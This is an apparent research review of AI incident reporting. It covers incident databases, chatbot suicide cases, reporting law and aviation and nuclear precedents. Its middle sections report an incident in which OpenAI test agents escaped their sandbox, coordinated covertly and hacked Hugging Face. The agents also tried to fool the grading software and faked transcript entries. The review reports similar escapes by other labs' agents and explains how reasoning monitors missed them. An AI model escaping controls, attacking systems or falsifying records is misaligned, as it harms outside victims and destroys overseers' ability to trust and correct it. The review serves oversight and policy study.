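The other devices may have caused harm that went unreported. If software overlooks a tumour on a scan, the doctor may never find out, or may attribute the harm to the disease. Babic and colleagues also found that many reports lacked basic information, and that the FDA's categories suited broken equipment better than faults peculiar to AI. For example, a model can lose accuracy because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data, although nothing has malfunctioned in the usual sense. The reports also don't show how often doctors used each device, so the FDA's data, like the press databases, lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate of harm.

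The OECD has tried to make incident reports comparable. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened, who suffered harm, how severe it was and what the AI system was doing. Governments can adapt the framework to their own laws. McGregor writes that the AI Incident Database helped lay the framework's foundations and prompted work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. However, Matias and Zhang wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (October 2026) that no standards for AI incidents existed yet.

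With a common form, researchers could combine records from several countries and recognise when two of them describe the same event. But companies have a strong reason not to fill it in. McGregor points out that a candid internal account of how a product hurt someone is what the victim's lawyers would demand in court. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about them. Starting there is politically realistic, but it would leave harms to chatbot users, which can lead to expensive lawsuits, until later.

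### Chatbots and mental health

The press and the courts supply individual cases of psychological harm to chatbot users. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 has 11 entries on chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice, including a suicide in Montreal and a suicide attempt in California. A later entry, which the AI Incident Database lists under *Large language model developers*, concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon whose parents say ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking. The editors hedge the titles of such entries with words like "allegedly" and "reportedly". Bereaved families have sued chatbot companies, and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, has settled a case over a teenager's suicide. A settlement ends a lawsuit without a court deciding whether the chatbot caused the death.

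An incident database can contain many more entries than distinct incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's monitor for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

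A search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated the number of harms in each entry, giving a total of 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two general entries, one of them about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The six individual cases from 2025 hardly affected the total.

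OpenAI had published those estimates in October 2025. It reported that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares equal about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

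Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate whether chatbots were becoming safer. They assumed that 0.15% of American chatbot users talk about suicide or self-harm each week, whichever chatbot they use. They also applied OpenAI's grades for its own models, which imply that about 60% of responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million went badly, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million went badly. The number that went badly rose by a factor of 1.7 while the total tripled, so the share that went badly fell by about 44%.

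Those yearly totals hide a sharp change during 2025. The same assumptions give these weekly figures for the first and last months of the period:

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American weekly users | 34 million | 243 million |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (0.15%) | 51,000 | 364,500 |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations that went badly | about 31,000 | about 29,000 |

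On these figures, there were no more bad conversations per week at the end of the period than at the start, even though there were seven times as many users. An analyst who looked only at the yearly totals would conclude that the problem was still growing.

The estimate rests on weak assumptions, however. OpenAI graded its models on especially challenging conversations, so the true share of bad responses in ordinary ones is probably lower. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's figures apply to other companies' chatbots, some of which are designed to agree with their users and are popular with teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues put a weight of only 59% on their conclusion that exposure is growing while the harm rate falls. They put 10% on both rising and left the rest unclassified.

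Neither the individual cases nor OpenAI's percentages show that chatbots cause suicide or psychosis. The global suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have confided in it. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 5%, it would cause about 3,600 more deaths a year, but nobody could tell from news stories which deaths those were. There would also be no stories about the people who survived if it instead lowered the rate by 5%. OpenAI's percentages have the same limitation, because people who are already suicidal or psychotic may seek out a chatbot that is available at any hour.

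To learn whether chatbots cause harm, researchers need to know what would have happened to similar people without them, or with a different version. Comparing heavy users with light users would not show this, because loneliness or illness may have caused the heavy use. A randomised trial avoids that problem. It would be unethical to give some people a chatbot known to be worse, but a company about to release an improved safeguard could give it to randomly chosen users first and to everybody else some months later. With users' consent, researchers could compare the two groups' hospital admissions or answers to a standard questionnaire.

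To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in a death rate of 9 per 100,000, a trial of this kind would have to follow roughly four million people in each group for a year. Suicide attempts and severe symptoms are much more common, so a smaller trial could measure those. Where no trial is possible, researchers could compare the same person's weeks of heavy and light use. This removes differences between people, but a crisis may still have caused the heavy use. Both designs require chat logs linked to health data, which a database of news stories cannot provide.

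### What the databases are good for

A single well-documented entry is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, even if the rest of the database is biased. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, for example, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues compared the risks that developers had listed in the documentation of nearly 460,000 AI models with risks from academic work and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Fraud and manipulation were common in the incidents, but both developers and researchers had paid little attention to them. A developer could reasonably respond by adding fraud to its list of scenarios.

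Researchers had concentrated on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. This is weak evidence that they were worrying about the wrong things, because some harms are less likely to be recorded. Scams are easier to report as news than a gradual loss of privacy, because they have a victim, a date and a sum of money. The database also cannot include catastrophes that have not happened yet.

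Entries can also prompt people to investigate. Abraham and colleagues read the stories behind the self-driving entries and identified when the robotaxi company Cruise expanded in California and when it stopped operating. Their statistical analysis of the counts had partly missed these changes. They already knew the industry well, so this was an easy test. Their paper also describes how such work can be overstated. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian attributed the finding to a "study".

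The third use is to check risk models against past incidents. Once analysts have removed duplicates and doubtful cases, the remaining incidents set a minimum for the true number, so a prediction of 20 cases of voice-cloning fraud in a year when the press documented 50 must be too low. The check cannot identify overestimates, because the database does not show how many victims never spoke to a journalist. A prediction of 50,000 cases could be right or far too high. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that sources often disagree about the size of losses, and that it can be hard to tell how much the AI and the human each contributed to an attack.

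The databases are less useful for working out why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they hold mostly high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into broad groups.

To find out why an AI system failed, an investigator usually needs its logs, its instructions and the exact version in use, which only the developer or the company running the system can supply.

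## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the rules on reporting

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let outside researchers read the models' logs, so investigators know far more about this incident than about most incidents in the public databases. Yet California officials said the state's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report it.

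### How the break-in happened and came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any of its models. OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on one task. The company meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

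Some of the stuck agents got around both restrictions. They exchanged information on an improvised message board, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for anything that might help them pass. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, took control of parts of its infrastructure and obtained a limited amount of private data. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the right string, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading software to check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

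Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own network, which the agents had also attacked. Staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July. OpenAI might well have caught the agents without Hugging Face's announcement, but only after they had done the damage.

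OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy agent activity crashed a shared service, and security staff repaired it and let testing resume. The people who led the repair did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

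### What the two investigations established

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, after the security company CrowdStrike helped check them. According to the findings, nobody stopped the agents in time because OpenAI had not run its monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, running models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

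Both estimates come from OpenAI, the company at fault. It had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the monitoring estimate is weak evidence of how quickly it would notice a different kind of escape.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a separate report on the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking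 incident* (2026) notes that only one or two agents were previously believed to be responsible. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

METR also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all small and easy to spot. The two reports differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says the search for solutions was a primary driver of the attack, while METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the grading software worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters legally because California's law covers some kinds of deception but not ordinary cheating.

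OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's network. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the researchers had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it handled the incident. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the warning in May did not lead to action.

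OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report notes every important removal. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. METR also admits that when it edited the report, it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

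### Other escapes and what the earlier silence was worth

Other developers soon disclosed similar events. Anthropic reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. It also describes an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox.

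Some events were discovered only through later review. OpenAI found earlier cases of unauthorised communication between agents by searching the records of past training runs. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two cases at Anthropic. One model could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic did not detect until late September. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident.

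Before July, then, the lack of public reports was weak evidence that AI agents were not breaking into outside systems. Bayes' theorem shows how weak it could be. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that there have been five break-ins in the past year or none, and that each break-in has a 10% chance of becoming public. If there were five, the probability of hearing about none of them is:

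0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that there have been five break-ins or none, and that each break-in independently has a 10% chance of becoming public. The probability of hearing nothing is then about 59% if there were five break-ins and 100% if there were none. After hearing nothing, the observer's belief that there were five should fall from 50% to 0.59/1.59, or about 37%. If each break-in had a 90% chance of becoming public, that belief should fall to about one in 100,000.

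Nobody knows the chance of disclosure, but developers were not monitoring all of their tests and often had no duty to report what they found. The calculation also assumes that each break-in becomes public independently of the others. A developer that leaves a whole class of tests unmonitored will miss every break-in in that class, which makes a lack of public reports even less informative.

The disclosures after July are equally poor evidence that break-ins were becoming more common, because companies had begun to search for them. No one can calculate a rate without knowing how many tests the companies ran. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face count as one event for estimating how often escapes happen, because they recruited one another through a shared message board.

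### Whether the law required a report

Three laws might have required OpenAI to report the incident, though New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches |
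| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
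| Publicity | Exempt from public records requests | No duty on the developer to publish the report | No duty on the developer to publish the report |

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, with the same definition and deadline as New York's. It also takes effect in 2027.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that counts as a catastrophe, so only the provision on deception could apply. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates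 a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought ExploitGym was arguably not designed to elicit deception, because it is a test of hacking. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had yet said whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the condition on catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

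METR's report came out sixteen days after the hearing. Its evidence of faked transcripts strengthens the case for deception but does not settle it, because the agents were trying to fool the grading software and not necessarily OpenAI's staff. Whether the incident met the condition on catastrophic risk is also debatable, although OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" about loss of control.

The larger difficulty is that a company has to answer these questions before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need the reports to find out whether an event involved deception or a greater risk to the public. They add that even a compulsory report needs little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI voluntarily announced the incident one day after connecting its agents to the attack, sooner than any of the three laws would have required. Its later report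 contained much more than California requires.

**The European Union.** OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters thinks in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the AI Act exempts the testing of models before they reach the market.

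The duty to report depends partly on which model took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it. Only about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. If OpenAI had been testing only its unreleased model, the exemption might have covered the same break-in, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

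It is also unclear whether the attack meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that it caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as "RubyGems", and that the law is unclear about how severe an incident has to be.

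The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. By the end of August it had sent requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than thirty other providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents they had had and what they had changed. On 24 November Uuk described the Commission only as gathering information, but on 30 November Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. If the Commission tries to penalise either company, it may have to decide how far the exemption for testing extends.

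No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped. Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that all fifty states require notice when certain personal data leak. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) says that data protection law in Britain and the EU applies in the same way when there is no human attacker. These duties often fall on the victim. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* observes that a company in Hugging Face's position may have to notify regulators and insurers before it knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI laboratory attacked it.

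### Near misses and aviation's confidential reports

None of these laws clearly covers what OpenAI's team saw in late May, when agents had got around their restrictions but had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. Airlines learned from a crash why such warnings should be shared. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the near miss.

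The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report mistakes and close calls in confidence. It depends on three things:

- **Immunity.** If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection does not extend to crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.
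- **An independent recipient.** The reports go to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA handed over the job in 1976 because people were reluctant to confess to their own regulator.
- **Shared lessons.** NASA removes names and other identifying details, warns the people who can fix a hazard, and publishes reports in a searchable database and a monthly bulletin.

Aviation keeps this system separate from accident investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can demand evidence without waiting to be invited. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how compulsory and voluntary channels can work together. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favour combining the two.

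NASA's system would be hard to copy for AI. Removing the name from a pilot's report usually hides who made it, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are so few frontier developers that anybody in the industry could guess which one had reported 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Immunity would also protect a company less. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away, while a developer fears lawsuits that no agency can prevent. A developer may also never learn of a close call unless it is monitoring its agents, whereas a pilot usually notices one.

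The US government took some steps in this direction in October 2026. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published their guide to control incidents, in which AI agents compromise their operator's controls. As Hoefer explains, the agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. They ask developers to preserve evidence, look for root causes and share their findings with all three agencies.

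Under that guide, the unauthorised internet access in late May would probably count as a full control incident, because it breached OpenAI's controls even though it harmed no one outside the company. The federal definition is therefore much more useful than California's for catching problems early. But the guide is voluntary, so it cannot give companies the kind of legal protection that makes pilots willing to report.

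### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published seven recommendations for reporting laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* urges governments to:

1. require reports of near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events;
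4. make it easier to trace an agent to its operator;
5. specify what data developers must keep;
6. try out legal protection for early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

GovAI uses the Hugging Face incident as its main illustration, so the proposals naturally address it, but some would have made more difference than others.

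**Near misses and internal use.** Extending the reporting rules to near misses and internal use might have done the most good, because the late-May warning came about six weeks before the attack. A duty to report it would have required somebody at OpenAI to collect such observations and explain them to people outside. But a reporting law is less effective when a company's own staff do not recognise the importance of what they have seen. EU law may have applied only because some of the agents happened to be copies of a released model, and covering internal use would also remove that dependence on chance.

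The usual objection is that officials would receive too many reports. A single test at OpenAI can involve tens of thousands of agents, so a week of testing might produce thousands of reports if every attempt to cheat needed its own. It would be more sensible to require one report for each underlying failure, and only when an agent has got past a control. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic reports for less urgent events. A company busy containing an incident could send a brief notice first and a full report later.

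**Independent investigation and record-keeping.** METR put the number of attacking agents in the hundreds, which shows what outside investigators can add. But its access depended on OpenAI's invitations. It had about 285 transcripts during its first two visits and received the fuller set only when OpenAI invited it back a third time. An investigator with legal powers could have demanded that set at the start, along with the records from May.

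Cost is a weak objection here. METR's work took three people six days on site and about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. A full investigation would cost several times as much, but developers would need one only after serious events. Keeping records is cheaper. Transcripts from a test with 50,000 agents, at five million tokens each (tokens are the short chunks of text a model processes), would take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

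Poor record-keeping left gaps in the evidence about this incident. When OpenAI's staff repaired the crashed service in early July, they unintentionally wiped the agents' first message board. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to alter it. Most of METR's transcripts also had small gaps. METR thinks it had slightly over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board, which is good by the standards of incident databases. But an agent that falsifies its transcript might also delete the most revealing part, so the missing activity could include the most important evidence. Developers therefore need to store copies where the agents cannot reach them.

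**Tracing agents.** Hugging Face waited five days to learn who had attacked it, and better tracing could have shortened that wait. But a tracing system can't rely on agents that fake their own transcripts to identify themselves, so it would have to use records held by the developer or by the companies that carry its traffic. Those records would not help trace a downloaded model running on a private machine.

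**Legal protection.** Fear of liability is the most serious obstacle to candid reports. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's admission that a team saw warning signs in May could help such a case. Another company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it should publish less, or avoid looking too closely at its old logs.

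IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker protection, because it does not stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

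Complete immunity would go too far, because a developer could then damage another company's systems and escape the consequences by reporting promptly. Aviation's distinction between near misses and accidents is a reasonable compromise. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported the events of late May without the report being used against it, but would still have had to answer for the harm to Hugging Face in July. The protection should also lapse if a company reports a near miss and then does nothing about it, because otherwise companies could gain immunity without fixing the problems they report.

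**Repairs and shared lessons.** OpenAI has announced many changes, including a rule that staff must pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But METR did not examine the repairs, and no reporting law made OpenAI prove to outsiders that they worked. GovAI's proposal for follow-up would close that gap.

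Sharing the lessons of an escape raises a security problem, because a full account may describe flaws in software that other companies still use. California avoids this by exempting incident reports from public records requests, but confidentiality alone would also keep the lessons from other developers. Officials could withhold the technical details until the software's makers have fixed the flaws, and release the rest immediately. Other developers could then learn that OpenAI had left its monitoring off during a hacking test, and that a warning from one team never reached the people who could have stopped it, without being told how the agents got out.

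## The 1975 reactor safety study and the accidents that followed

Nuclear regulators had to judge the risk of a meltdown before any American commercial power reactor of the usual type had suffered one. In the early 1970s a team of engineers broke the accident down into smaller failures, such as broken pumps and stuck valves, for which records existed. Reactors have run for another half-century since, long enough to check the team's estimate.

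### Why accident statistics were no help

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated how often American reactors would have serious accidents and how much these would harm the public. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

The team concentrated on core melts, because only melting fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity. A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep cooling it. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts.

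Reactors of the type studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record could only show that a reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown was below about 1.5%. Including military reactors brought the total to almost 2,000 reactor-years and lowered the bound to 0.15%. Showing that meltdowns happen no more than once in 20,000 reactor-years would have required the 100 reactors expected by 1980 to run for 600 years without one.

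Earlier attempts to estimate the chance of a reactor accident had gone badly. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 government study which estimated that the worst accident would kill 3,400 people. The study took the probability of that accident, around one in a million per reactor-year, from a poll of experts, and the government admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. According to *WASH-1400*, a history published by the regulator (Bartel, 2016), a contractor in the mid-1960s calculated a yearly chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Officials saw that these figures were far too low, and attributed much of the error to the difficulty of allowing for several parts failing from the same cause.

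### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and works forward, branching at each safety system depending on whether that system does its job. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the possible causes. Where several things must all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure. Where any one failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small. Engineers call the whole method probabilistic risk assessment.

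Suppose that a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years on average. It has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails 1 time in 100. The event tree asks whether the first pump works and, if not, whether the second does. The core melts only if both fail:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million a year

Nobody has to watch a reactor for a million years to get this number. Records of lost cooling and of pumps are enough. But the multiplication assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that both run on the same power supply, which fails 1 time in 1,000. The fault tree for the backup cooling now has two routes to failure. Either the power fails, or the power works and both pumps break down:

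0.001 + (0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

0.01 × 0.0011 = 0.000011, or 11 in a million a year

The shared power supply makes a melt eleven times as likely, even though it is ten times as reliable as either pump. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. Common-cause failures also affect which repairs are worth making. An engineer who overlooked the power supply would think that a third pump made a melt a hundred times less likely, cutting the chance from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million. With the power supply included, the third pump would cut it only from 11 in a million to 10.

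The real trees were far larger. The trees for one of the two reactors the team analysed contained about 130,000 possible sequences, but the engineers could discard most of these as physically meaningless. If the electricity had failed, for instance, they did not need to consider whether each electric pump would start. They took failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves from nuclear plants and other industries, and these rates were typically uncertain by a factor of three to ten. Data on human error were even sparser, so the team relied partly on judgment. It could compare its predictions with operating records for only two safety systems, and both predictions were within a factor of about two of the records.

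The team left sabotage out of its estimate because it found no convincing way to say how likely anyone was to attempt it.

### The estimate and the Lewis review

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound six times higher, at 3 in 10,000. The main estimate was about fifty times the often-quoted figure of one in a million. But the team expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant, so it estimated a very low risk to the public. It thought its probabilities for accidents with a given death toll could be too high or too low by a factor of five. In the executive summary, the team wrote that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which began the study, had already compared the odds of a major accident to drawing four of a kind at poker twice. The comparison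 was misleading because people can calculate poker odds exactly but could only estimate the odds of a reactor accident.

After a congressman complained that the study gave a false impression of certainty, the regulator appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They could not tell whether the study's estimate was too high or too low, because it contained errors in both directions. The treatment of common causes may have lowered it, while ignoring operators' ability to improvise in an emergency raised it.

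In March 1975, while the study was still under way, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrated both problems. It damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Operators kept the core covered with water partly by using a pump meant for another purpose. A reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

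Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the Browns Ferry fire, and Lewis and colleagues used it to show how a probability can be meaningless. The last four working relief valves had failed after five and a half hours. The team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. They had actually failed because their shared tank of compressed air ran out. The reviewers wrote that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

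They also pointed out that no set of trees can be complete. Even so, they judged the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more, especially to identify the most important kinds of accident. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below the upper limit set by operating experience.

The regulator largely accepted the criticism. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing the agency's endorsement of the executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The agency no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff they could still use the method to compare accident sequences, but needed adequate data before using it to estimate absolute probabilities.

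### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps should have taken over, but a maintenance error had disabled them. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

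The study had anticipated this general kind of accident. Earlier safety work had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that large ruptures accounted for only about a tenth of the risk of a meltdown. Small leaks and routine disturbances followed by equipment failures mattered much more. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect this finding or the importance of human error.

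The operators misread an instrument and so turned off pumps that they needed. As Bartel notes, the study's trees contained no such sequence. The study had also analysed a different manufacturer's reactor. An analyst can count how often a pump fails to start, but it is much harder to list every sensible-looking action that a confused person might take.

The public received no significant dose of radiation, which was close to what the study had led people to expect from a typical melt. The study was too pessimistic in predicting that molten fuel would eventually melt through the floor of the building. At Three Mile Island, the fuel never left the reactor vessel.

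### Checking the estimate against later melts

The reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine melted down in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima in Japan did so in 2011. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, in which the study's estimate would predict one melt. How badly the estimate did depends on what one counts:

| What to count | Events | Reactor-years (approximate) | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the estimate is right |
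|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted core at the three plants | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
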